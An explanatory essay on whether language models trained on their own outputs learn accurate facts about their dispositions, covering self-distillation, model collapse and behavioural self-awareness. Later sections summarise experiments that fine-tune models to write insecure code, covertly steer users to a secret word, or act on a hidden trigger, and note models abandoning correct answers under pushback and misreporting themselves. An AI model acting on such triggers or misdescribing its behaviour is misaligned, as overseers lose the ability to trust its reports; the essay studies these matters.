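# Do language models trained on their own outputs learn accurate facts about their dispositions?

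## Training on a model's own outputs, and what counts as self-knowledge

Developers train large language models first on text written by people and then, increasingly, on text the models themselves produced. Suppose a developer trains a model on several thousand of its own replies, then asks it how often it gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back. The question is whether training on this large sample of its own behavior makes the model's answer more accurate.

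A model's actual behavior is easy to measure and compare with its own forecast. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic subjects. After a model answered, a simulated user insisted that a different option was correct. The study measured how often the model abandoned initially correct answers in each subject, and asked the model to forecast that rate. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, forecast 0% for itself in every subject. The measured rates varied by subject, so 0% could not have been right for all of them. In the paper's worked example, Llama also forecast 0% for "a capable AI assistant", so its answer about itself contained nothing specific to Llama.

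### How a model's outputs become training data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software writes a reply by sampling, which means repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities and appending it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make those texts more probable. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter requires fewer computing resources because it adjusts only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Neither sampling nor fine-tuning marks a text as the model's own work, so whatever a model learns about itself this way has to come from the content of the text or from the change in its weights.

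Self-distillation means training a model on outputs, or output probabilities, that a copy of itself produced. In the simplest version, the developer uses raw samples. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, threw out only empty replies and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned on the rest without checking whether any program worked. This raised the share of problems in the test set LiveCodeBench v6 that Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, solved at the first attempt from 42.4% to 55.3%. The researchers supplied only the problems and the sampling settings, which were a shifted temperature and a cut-off that excluded improbable tokens. These settings changed the model's output distribution, and fine-tuning made the change permanent. Changing the original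 model's temperature without any training only moved its score between 41.3% and 43.5%.

No sentence in that training set described the model. Yet if the model had correctly reported beforehand that it solves about two such problems in five, the same report would have been wrong afterwards. (Developers who repeat this kind of training over many rounds also risk model collapse, the loss of rare outputs and of variety.)

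Many methods filter the model's outputs and train only on those that score well. Lee (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, had Qwen3 models write several solutions to each question, judge them repeatedly, and train on the ones they accepted. The models' scores in mathematics, science and code rose without any answer key. The quality of the filter can matter a great deal. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) compares filters on a coding task, using 67 samples for each. Training on samples that passed a strict filter improved the model, while a lenient filter led to no change. These results need not conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who needed no filter but used about 150 times as many samples and changed the sampling settings.

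The only new information that filtering adds to a model's outputs is whether each reply passed, which is information about the task. The filtered set is worse evidence about the model than raw samples are, because the filter discards the failures. Anyone who read the remaining replies as a record of the model's behavior would conclude that it is nearly always right.

A pass-or-fail verdict also covers the whole reply and gives no hint of where the reply went wrong. An informed teacher supplies that detail. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, run two copies of one model. The student copy receives only a problem, for example to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher copy receives the problem together with a reference solution, which ends in 14. The student writes a reply, and at every position n in it both copies give their probabilities for the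 next token. Training reduces the average over n of

D( p(next token | problem, solution, reply so far) ‖ p(next token | problem, reply so far) )

where D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Only the student learns. The text is on-policy, meaning that it comes from the model as it currently is, and what enters from outside is the solution, spread over the tokens of the reply. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the two copies differed most on tokens of style, far more than on mathematically meaningful ones, and they capped the contribution of each token so that style would not dominate the training. A procedure meant to teach mathematics can evidently push on other habits as well. The extra material need not come from outside, either: *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) lists variants in which the teacher copy works from a problem brief that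 the model wrote, or from a stand-in solution on which the model's own samples agree.

In self-play, copies of the model take all the roles. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has one model act as both a Challenger, which learns to write harder prompts, and a Solver, which learns to answer them. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses a similar pair, a proposer and a solver, and adds an environment that checks the proposed tasks and returns feedback, which provides information from outside the model. Self-play transcripts show how the model responds to a partner, but that partner is the same model and may push back much less or much more than a human user would.

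A developer can also ask a model to write documents about itself, such as essays on its character or stories in which it politely stands its ground, and then train it on them. These documents are synthetic data (training text written by the same model or another one) that make claims about the model. The claims come from the developer's instructions and from what the model already tends to write about AI assistants, and nobody has to measure whether they are true. If Llama wrote such an essay about pushback, it might well write that it never gives in.

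Records of a model's behaviour come from running it and measuring what it does. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave a model a prompt, took some property of its reply, and turned the pair into a question with a known answer. In one example, the prompt is "Early in 1931, the" and the model continues with "Kingdom of Nejd". The training question asks for the second character of the output the model would give, and the label is "i". They trained each model on 30,000 such items.

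Labels can also record what makes a behaviour change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a small function in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's parameters from max and min to a and b, it made the error in 1 of 30. The question of whether that edit would change the model's description is therefore labelled "Yes". Blandfort and Pawar used rates as labels. They showed a model several example questions of one kind and asked how many of 100 such questions it would answer yes to. The label was the model's measured figure, such as 83. In another version, the label was how far that figure was above or below the average of other models, such as −17, which removes whatever the models have in common.

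Of these sources, only the behavioural records reliably put true statements about the model into the training text. With the others, a model would have to infer its tendencies from examples or from some internal trace of how it produces text, and whether it can is an empirical question.

### One reply and a rate over many

A disposition is how a model tends to behave over a range of situations, which researchers measure as a rate. A self-report is a model's statement about its own behaviour, made without performing that behaviour. A self-prediction is a self-report about what the model would do on a given prompt or set of prompts, which a researcher then scores against what the model does. For example, "I would stand by a correct answer" is a self-report, and it becomes a self-prediction once there are prompts to test it on.

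Predicting a single reply and predicting a rate of behavior may require different abilities. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a single reply by self-simulation, computing internally what it would say to the prompt and then reporting the relevant property of that reply. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that this method does not work for a rate, such as the share of arguments in which the model gives in, because one run through the model yields one reply to one prompt, while the rate depends on hundreds of replies that the model is not computing at that moment. One of their results fits this hypothesis. After they trained Llama-3.3-70B on 30,000 questions about single replies, following the approach of Binder and colleagues, its accuracy on new questions of that kind rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reported and measured rates only went from +0.18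 to +0.19.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between short-term and long-term prediction. In the short-term task, a model predicts a detail of its reply, such as the fourth word. In the long-term task, it predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it will choose after reasoning at length. Both tasks concern one prompt at a time, so success at either does not show that a model knows its dispositions. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested a different ability, which is noticing a concept that an experimenter has planted in the model's internal activations. He found that the best models could do this about 20% of the time.

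### Scoring a self-prediction

When a model's predictions about itself have right answers, the share it gets right can be a badly misleading measure of self-knowledge. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of questions of this kind, gives the example of a model whose answer flips on only 5% of items when someone edits the prompt. The model could be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no flip", with no idea which edits matter. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy of a dummy predictor, which for yes-or-no questions always gives the most common answer. The model with 95% accuracy then has a skill of zero. A model whose answers flip half the time, and which predicts the flips with 70% accuracy, has a skill of 0.20 and plainly shows more self-knowledge.

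For predicted rates, Blandfort and Pawar mainly use the correlation with measured rates across situations, here the MMLU subjects. It is 1 when the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, and they score a constant answer such as Llama's 0% as zero. A model could understate every rate by 20 points and still have a correlation of 1, so they also report the average error and its direction. With twenty questions per subject, the measured rates are themselves rough, and even a perfect forecaster would score below 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this upper limit for each model and test, and drop the cases where the behaviour is too noisy or too constant to rank.

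Always predicting the most common answer is an easy baseline to beat. A harder one is the generic baseline, which predicts a model's behaviour from how AI assistants behave in general, without asking the model about itself. One way to make such a prediction is to average the measured rates of other models. For Llama and pushback, this average ranked the subjects with a correlation of +0.37, while Llama's own predictions reached only +0.20, even with the exact test questions in front of it. A model can thus give fairly accurate self-reports because it resembles other assistants and has read a good deal about them. Failing to beat this baseline means more for some behaviours than for others. Models largely find the same exam subjects hard, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation there is peculiar to one model, so self-knowledge can add hardly anything.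 On tests of whether a model acting as an airline agent breaks company policy, the share is about 97%.

Cross-prediction tests the stronger claim that a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that another model given the same data would lack. Researchers train a second model on the first model's behaviour and ask it to predict the first. If the first model still predicts itself better, that suggests privileged access. Binder and colleagues found that a Llama model predicted itself better than GPT-4o did by 17 percentage points, even though GPT-4o was the stronger model and they had trained it on the same facts about Llama. Naphade and colleagues report that, even without special training, models predict themselves better than their peers predict them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict it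 more than explanations by other models do. However, Zeng and colleagues found that a trained Qwen model could predict Llama better than a trained Llama could. Neither kind of result is conclusive alone, because a second model may do worse if its training set was too small to convey the first model's habits, and a model may be worse at predicting itself simply because it is weaker at the task.

A model can also describe itself accurately without privileged access. Binder and colleagues discuss the statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the model's training included many corrections of its multiplication, another model could have drawn the same conclusion from the same data, so the statement shows no introspection. It is still true and useful to someone deciding whether to trust the model's arithmetic.

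### Three possible outcomes

Training a model on its own outputs may teach it about itself, in which case its self-reports would move towards its measured behaviour by more than generic knowledge of AI assistants can explain. Or the training may only make the model better at code or mathematics, while its self-reports for pushback stay at 0%. The available figures for Llama and pushback do not clearly distinguish these outcomes. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama on records of its answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions. The correlation for its self-reports about caving went from zero to −0.24 when the labels were plain rates, and to +0.33 when they were differences from other models. With only 34 subjects, chance alone can produce correlations not far from these.

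The remaining possibility is that training changes the model's behaviour but not its description of that behaviour. Suppose a model gives in during 30% of arguments and reports 30%. If a round of self-distillation lowers the rate to 15% and the model still reports 30%, its self-report has become false. Training on records of behaviour carries the same risk, since the labels describe the model as it was before training. Zeng and colleagues took most of their labels from the untrained model, and found no significant difference when they updated the labels during training. Blandfort and Pawar measured their models again after training and found that the behaviour had changed, slightly in some models and substantially in Llama. A test that compares the new self-report with the old behaviour would count a model as accurate for describing how it used to behave.

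## What a model's own samples can teach it in theory

Suppose a model refuses 30% of a certain class of requests, and a developer fine-tunes it on its own replies, sampled without altering its probabilities. About 30% of the replies to such requests will be refusals, so a person could learn the rate by counting them. Fine-tuning makes each reply a little more probable instead of counting refusals, and when the replies are the model's own, these changes cancel out on average.

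### Why raw samples give no average push

Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x. Fine-tuning on a reply moves the weights in the direction that raises log p(y|x) fastest. That direction is the gradient, ∇ log p(y|x). To find the average push, weight the gradient for each possible reply by the chance of drawing that reply, and add up over all replies:

Σ p(y|x) ∇ log p(y|x) = Σ ∇p(y|x) = ∇ Σ p(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

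The first step holds because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so weighting by p cancels the division. The rest follows because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1 whatever the model's weights are, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

In the refusal example, suppose a single quantity, the log-odds of refusing, controls whether the model refuses. At a refusal rate of 0.30, training on one refusal raises the log-odds by 0.7 units, and training on one compliant reply lowers them by 0.3. In a typical hundred replies, the 30 refusals raise the log-odds by 21 and the 70 compliant replies lower them by 21, so the changes cancel.

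Zhang and colleagues give the same derivation and conclude that training on unaltered samples produces no signal. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) proves a version of this result for each token separately, and notes that the cancellation holds only in expectation, not for each sample. A batch that happens to contain 35 refusals still pushes the rate up.

Strictly, the result covers only the first update. That update changes the model slightly, but the remaining samples still come from the earlier version. On average, training on them moves the model back towards that version, so a single pass over a large set of samples should not change the model much.

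The same reasoning applies to the model's answers about itself. When the weights change slightly, the probability that the model answers "30%" when asked how often it refuses changes in proportion. If the average change in the weights is zero, the average change in this probability is also zero to first order, and what remains depends on the square of the step size. A model that refuses 30% of requests but reports 0% should therefore still be wrong by 30 percentage points, on average, after the training. Adding its own answers to "How often do you refuse?" to the training data would not help, because "0%" would appear in them as often as the model already gives that answer.

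If a model's samples happen to contain more refusals than usual, training on them might still shift both its behaviour and its description of that behaviour toward refusal. That would keep an accurate self-report accurate as the model changes, but it would not systematically correct one that was wrong at the start.

### What breaks the balance

Real training departs from these conditions in several ways, and even small departures matter. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had a small Qwen model answer 3,000 factual questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. The model's entropy, which measures how uncertain it is about the next token, fell by 60% between the first set of answers and the fifth.

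They traced most of the fall in entropy to their standard procedure of training on each answer twice. By the second pass, the model has already moved towards those particular answers, and training on them again moves it further from the wider distribution they came from. Training on each answer once raised the share of entropy the model kept after a round from about 80% to 94%. Less training does not explain the whole gain, because a control that trained on half the answers twice, for the same number of steps, kept only 88%.

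The rest of the fall came from the sampling settings. The standard procedure drew only from the most probable tokens that together held 95% of the probability. If one token had at least 95% by itself, the software always chose it. This happened at 73% of positions at the start and 90% after five rounds, so narrowing in one round led to more in the next. When Sumit and colleagues removed both the cut-off and the second pass, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first set of answers and 0.296 in the fifth. The zero-gradient argument predicts this result, but they ran this version only once.

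Sampling below a temperature of 1 has a similar effect, as Zhang and colleagues show, because it shifts probability towards the tokens that were already most likely. If a refusal depends on a single token with probability 0.30, sampling at temperature 0.5 produces refusals about 16% of the time, and training on these samples moves the model's refusal rate towards that figure. A second round at the same setting would move it towards about 3%.

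Adaptive optimisers, such as Adam, can also upset the balance because they divide the step for each weight by the typical size of its recent gradients. In the extreme case, where each push was divided by its own size, every refusal would count +1 and every compliant reply −1, so 30 refusals would no longer cancel 70 compliant replies. Real optimisers average over many examples, which weakens the effect. Sumit and colleagues used an adaptive optimiser and list it only as a source of noise. Their flat-entropy run suggests that any steady drift from the optimiser was small in that setting.

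A developer may also generate the replies with a prompt that is absent during training. Suppose an instruction to be cautious raises the refusal rate to 60%, and the developer deletes the instruction before fine-tuning. The samples then come from a different distribution than the one being trained, and training on them pushes the model, on average, towards refusing 60% of the time without the instruction. Methods that use an informed teacher rely on the same kind of mismatch.

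The remaining departures are filtering, which is discussed more fully below, and labels in a new format. If someone counts the refusals and writes "You refuse 30% of these requests" as a training answer, the model would probably not have produced that sentence, so training on it does change the model. The label records the model's behaviour, but the counting happened outside the model. The other departures shift behaviour in a direction set by the procedure, and there is no reason for this to make self-reports more accurate.

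### A refusal rate as a random walk

Repeated training on a model's own samples can move its refusal rate a long way, even if the random changes average zero. Each round starts from the rate the previous round produced, including any chance excess or shortage of refusals, and nothing pulls the rate back to its original value. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, describe recursive training as a random walk in which the number of samples determines the length of each step and any bias in the estimation gives the walk a direction.

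We can follow such a walk by simplifying the refusal example so that each round draws 100 replies and produces a model whose refusal rate is the share of refusals among them. If the current rate is p, the next rate has mean p and variance p(1−p)/100. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves both facts for the frequency of a word in a body of text that a simple model repeatedly rewrites. Biologists call this process genetic drift, the chance loss of gene variants in small populations.

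The quantity p(1−p) measures how undecided the model is. It is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model always or never refuses. Its expected value after one round is

E[p′(1−p′)] = p − (p² + p(1−p)/100) = 0.99 · p(1−p)

so it shrinks by 1% a round. From a start of 0.30, the averages over many imagined runs are:

| Rounds | Average refusal rate | Average p(1−p) | Typical distance from 0.30 (standard deviation) |
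|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.208 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.190 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.127 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.028 | 0.43 |

The average refusal rate across runs stays the same, but few individual runs stay near it. Once a run's rate reaches 0 or 1, it stays there because the samples no longer contain the other kind of reply. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that every run eventually reaches 0 or 1. If the rate starts at 0.30, the model ends up never refusing in 70% of runs and always refusing in 30%.

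If the model's self-report stays at "30%" throughout, it is exactly right at the start. By the end it is wrong by 0.30 in 70% of runs and by 0.70 in the others, an average error of 0.42. A model that always reported "0%", as Llama did about giving in to pushback, would be wrong by 0.30 at the start and exactly right at the end in 70% of runs. In those runs, its self-report would become accurate because its behaviour drifted to match the report, without the model learning anything about itself.

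The final model is also much easier to predict. At the start, a forecaster who always guessed "complies" would correctly predict 70% of single replies. At the end, a forecaster who has seen any one reply can predict all the rest, and another model could do this just as well. A model could therefore become more accurate at predicting itself after several rounds of self-training entirely because its replies vary less. Zeng and colleagues subtract the accuracy of a dummy predictor, which would remove this false gain.

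The example assumes that every request has the same chance of being refused, which exaggerates the danger for some models. A model may refuse 30% of requests because it always refuses certain requests and never refuses others. Resampling the same prompts then doesn't change the rate, because no prompt gets a mix of refusals and answers. The random walk affects behaviour only on prompts that do get a mix.

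### From the walk to model collapse

The same process acts on every word, phrase and habit that a model produces by chance, and the rare ones disappear first. In a batch of M independent samples, something with frequency p is missing with probability (1−p)^M. Over repeated rounds, the effects accumulate and cause model collapse.

The early work used very simple models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, in a 2023 preprint and a 2024 paper in *Nature*, repeatedly fitted a bell curve to samples from the previous one. As Xu and colleagues recount, the curve's width shrank towards zero, while its centre could drift arbitrarily far from the true value. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues (2024) proved a similar loss of spread. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, later gave a short general proof that, without fresh data, an idealised loop of this kind ends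 with all its probability on a single outcome, which is determined by chance.

This can take many rounds. By a standard approximation from genetics, the refusal rate in the example takes about 120 rounds on average to reach 0 or 1. With 10,000 replies a round, it would take about 12,000 rounds, and the rate would typically move by one percentage point in the first five. Suresh and colleagues show that a rare item that appears λ times in the original data has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k) of surviving k rounds. A habit that shows up in 10 of 10,000 replies therefore has at least an 86% chance of surviving five rounds and at least an 18% chance of surviving fifty.

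### How fast language models collapse

Published experiments have often shown repeated phrases within ten rounds, far sooner than expected from these figures. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced much of the fast loss in their own experiments to the random seed. The software that samples tokens uses random numbers, and a seed fixes their sequence. In vLLM, a program for running language models, setting one seed for a batch gives every request in it the same random numbers, and reusing that seed in the next round repeats them.

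When all replies are sampled with the same random seed, a token that gets a favourable number at a certain position appears there in many unrelated replies. Training on those replies makes the token more probable, and if the next round reuses the seed, it gets the same favourable number again. Liu and Han trained StableLM-2-1.6B on 2,100 of its own texts a round and measured what fraction of its four-word sequences were unique. With a single reused seed, this fraction fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. It stayed at about 0.95 when they changed the shared seed each round, and above 0.99 when every request had its own seed, even if those seeds were reused each round. The rapid loss of variety therefore requires random numbers that are both shared across the batch and reused between rounds.

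Seven models from five families lost variety in this way when the seed was reused, but not when the seeds were independent. Liu and Han also found signs of the problem in data from an earlier study of model collapse, where three quarters of the texts in one released set appeared 54 to 60 times each. They did not check how many other reports of fast collapse have the same cause.

The repeated phrases came from the random numbers used in sampling, so even perfect knowledge of the model's original tendencies would not have been enough to predict them. But after three rounds they had become a real disposition of StableLM. When Liu and Han sampled the trained model with independent seeds, one phrase still opened 46% of its texts.

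With the seed problem removed, five of the eight models in the study drifted slowly, as expected from the theory, but three still became incoherent within three rounds, producing word lists or strings of punctuation. Their count of unique sequences stayed high because incoherent text seldom repeats.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured how much of the loss of rarer words is due to chance alone. He trained simple word-count models on text by Darwin and Melville, then on the models' own output for twelve rounds. The models lost about four in five of their rarer words, and predictions based on chance alone stayed within three percentage points of the results throughout. A small pretrained neural model, OPT-125m, kept 59% of its rarer words after ten rounds, compared with the 33% that chance alone predicted. Each round restarted from the original pretrained weights,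 which Le thinks probably reintroduced words that the training text had lost.

Neural networks can lose variety faster or more slowly than the random-walk formulas predict, so the formulas are a baseline for real models. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) found that two sequence-generating networks gave some probability to items they had never seen and so collapsed more slowly, while an image-generating network favoured its most common outputs and collapsed faster.

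Ordinary quality checks may miss the early stages of collapse. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that the entropy of a model's predictions shrinks, making its outputs easier to predict, well before standard validation scores worsen.

### Mixing in other data

Borkar shows that with any constant share of fresh samples from the original source, his idealised model no longer settles on one outcome. It stays correct on average but is noisier than the source. Le reports that in OPT-125m, making 30% of each round's text fresh raised the share of rarer words that survived ten rounds from 59% to 81%.

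How much fresh data a loop needs depends on what the developer wants to keep. In Gilestro's formula, the diversity preserved depends on the number of fresh samples per round and hardly at all on their share of the data. One fresh sample per round preserves two thirds of the original diversity and ten preserve 95%, regardless of the number of synthetic samples. Keeping one particular rare item takes far more fresh data. If the item appears once in 10,000 samples, even 10,000 fresh samples per round give only a 63% chance of including it in that round.

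Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, emphasise the share of real data instead. They derive an upper limit on a learner's error. The part of that limit that builds up over rounds stays bounded if a constant fraction of the data is real, but grows in proportion to the number of rounds as that fraction approaches zero. The two results are compatible because Gilestro calculates the diversity of an ideal copying process, while Fu and colleagues bound the error of a learner that may add its own mistakes each round.

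In the refusal example, the original source is the original model. If the developer saved it and added ten of its replies to the 100 new ones each round, the refusal rate would fluctuate around 0.30, typically within 0.10. A fixed report of "30%" would therefore remain roughly right.

Human-written text would not serve the same purpose. If people refuse 5% of such requests, mixing in their replies would pull the model's refusal rate towards 5%. Sumit and colleagues saw a broadly similar shift when they replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers from the question sets. Entropy grew by about 31% a round instead of staying level. So data that protects a model against collapse can also change the disposition that a self-report describes.

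### Adding selection

Selection changes a model's behaviour much faster than chance does. Suppose 30 of 100 replies are refusals and the developer discards half of the refusals before training. That leaves 15 refusals and 70 compliant replies, so the share of refusals falls from 0.30 to 15/85, or about 0.18. Each further round halves the odds of refusing again, and after five rounds the rate is near 1%. Larger samples slow the random walk but don't weaken the effect of selection. With 10,000 replies a round, chance typically moves the rate by half a percentage point in the first round, while selection moves it by twelve.

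The zero-gradient calculation shows why. Give each reply a weight w(y) of 1 if the developer keeps it and 0 otherwise. The average push becomes

Σ p(y|x) w(y) ∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ Σ p(y|x) w(y)

and the sum on the right is the probability that a reply passes the filter, which does depend on the weights. Training on filtered samples therefore pushes the model towards passing the filter. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes the same connection from the other side. It simplifies a reinforcement learning method with a pass-or-fail reward and arrives at ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own correct and sufficiently short replies.

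A filter can alter habits that its designer never considered. One that keeps only working programs will throw out every refusal to write code. Le found that the Darwin model kept 2% of its rarer words after twelve rounds when he selected text by how probable it was under separate reference text, compared with 20% when he kept a random half. Filters also do not reliably protect skills over many rounds. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) trained four families of code models on their own outputs for five rounds, using various review filters, and every model ended below its starting score. The coding gains that Zhang and colleagues found came from a single round.

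Nothing in the calculation updates the self-report to match the changed behaviour. The filter acts on replies to requests, and the question "How often do you refuse?" never appears in the training set. If the model still answers "30%", that answer is 12 points too high after one round of discarding and almost 29 points too high after five. A self-report can also become too low. A filter that favours agreeable replies would make a model give in to pushback more often, and an unchanged report would then understate this.

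The kept replies contain evidence of the new rate, since 18% of them are refusals, but the model's self-report will shift to match that rate only if the model can infer its tendencies from such examples.

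## Can models describe behaviour they learned from examples?

To report the refusal rate that filtering produced, a model would have to infer it from facts spread across its training data, none of which are in the prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, and language models can sometimes do it.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, replaced the names of five well-known cities, including Paris, with code numbers. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city of distances and compass directions between the coded city and known places. No single distance identifies Paris, and the training data never named it. When asked which city a code stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average.

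*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a model went from a description to a behaviour. For *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues trained a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. The model then replied in German when a prompt gave it the role of Pangolin. To report on behaviour it has learned, a model must instead go from examples to a description, as with the cities.

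### Models that call themselves risk-seeking

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models could take that step for their own behaviour. They fine-tuned models on choices that always favoured the riskier option, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one, but the data never labelled an option as risky. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models tended to call themselves risk-seeking. The ability to describe a behaviour learned in training, without having been trained to describe it, is called behavioural self-awareness.

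*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeats the risk experiment and two others from the same work with open models. In one question of the risk experiment, the model has to say in a single word whether it prefers risk or safety. In another, it has to rate its appetite for risk from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100. In the second experiment, a model learns to write insecure code and then has to say whether its code is secure. In the third, a model learns to steer a conversation until the user says a secret word, which the model must not say itself. The researchers then explain the game and ask the model what the secret word was.

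With adapters in every layer of the network, the models' answers matched the trained behaviour 100% of the time for risk, 82% for code, and about 70% for the two secret words. Some other tests have had worse results. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains an add-on to get models to describe their learned behaviour, calls their ability to do so without that training unreliable.

### Two ways to get the right answer

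Betley and colleagues could not tell whether the reports depended on the behaviour or whether both had "a common cause (two different effects of the same training data)". Morris and Plunkett (2025) quote this caveat in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They call the problem causal bypassing, meaning that training makes a self-report accurate without the state it describes causing the report.

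The model in the risk experiment may have inferred a fact about itself. On this reading, it holds something like the belief "I take risks" after training, and it uses that belief when someone asks about its behaviour.

The other explanation is that training created a single direction in the model's activations that pushes the whole model towards risk. Activations are the lists of numbers a network passes from layer to layer, and adding a fixed list to them, called a steering vector, can shift the output towards a concept such as caution. A push towards risk would make the model both choose the gamble and answer "risk" when a question offers risk or safety. The model would then describe itself correctly without having inferred anything about itself.

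These readings predict different things. A model that had inferred a fact about itself should be able to report when a behaviour occurs, for example that it gambles only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. It should also keep its description of itself separate from its descriptions of others. If the self-report comes from a single direction, adding that direction to every prompt should be enough to produce it, and the model should find conditional behaviour hard to describe. The direction might also affect other answers, so that the model described a typical assistant, or even a cautious accountant, as risk-seeking. The sample questions that Bozoukov and colleagues print are all about the model itself, so they cannot show whether this happens.

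### How far one direction goes

The smallest possible LoRA adapter is a good test of the one-direction reading. An adapter changes a layer's output for an input x by

(α/r) · B A x

where r is the adapter's rank, α is a scaling constant, and A and B are the trained matrices. When r = 1, A is a single row a and B a single column b, so the change is α(a·x)b. The prompt determines how large this change is and whether it is positive or negative, but the change always lies along b.

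Bozoukov and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter in one layer, then replaced it with a fixed steering vector that did not depend on the prompt. They either extracted the vector from the adapter's effects or trained it directly. The table shows the share of answers that matched the trained behaviour.

| What the researchers added to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
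|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Fixed vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Fixed vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The paper's tables give no rates for the models before training. However, when the researchers used the risk vectors on the code questions, or the code vectors on the risk questions, only 10% to 22% of answers matched, so the vectors are specific to their behaviours. The two sets of vectors were also nearly unrelated in direction, and removing the code component from the risk vectors left at least 92% of the risk answers intact. Learning each behaviour therefore seems to produce a separate ability to report it, and these models show no sign of a general ability to describe themselves that training switches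 on.

Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary adapter to make Gemma 3 12B choose safe or risky options, then recorded what the adapter added to the model's activations on a training example and on a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The additions were nearly parallel in every case, although the passage had nothing to do with the training task. Among the words that the safety-trained model's direction made more likely, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. They propose that the original model already represents such concepts, that many of its internal processes use them, and that fine-tuning simply pushes the activations towards the relevant one.

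This explanation also covers the coded cities, with a vector added only where the city's code name appears. It may narrow the gap between the two readings, because the inference could take place during training. Among the small changes to the weights that would help with the distances, one that makes "City 12345" behave like "Paris" helps with all of them at once. The model would then need no further reasoning when asked for the city's name.

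The results were less clear when the behaviour depended on a trigger. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to make risky choices when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Gemma did this almost perfectly on new examples, but it did worse than the untrained model when asked whether it had such a trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) takes this as a sign that self-reports get worse when behaviour depends on a trigger, as the one-direction reading predicts. But Betley and colleagues had better results with triggers in other models. Also, a fixed vector was enough to produce the conditional behaviour in Gemma, so behaviour produced by a single direction is not always unconditional.

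### Preferences too detailed for one word

A model has only two answers to choose from when a question offers "risk" or "safety". Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for much more detail. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each making one kind of purchase. Macbeth, for instance, was choosing between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute i received a random weight wᵢ between −100 and +100, and Macbeth always took the option with the higher total

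w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where xᵢ is the option's normalised score on that attribute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.

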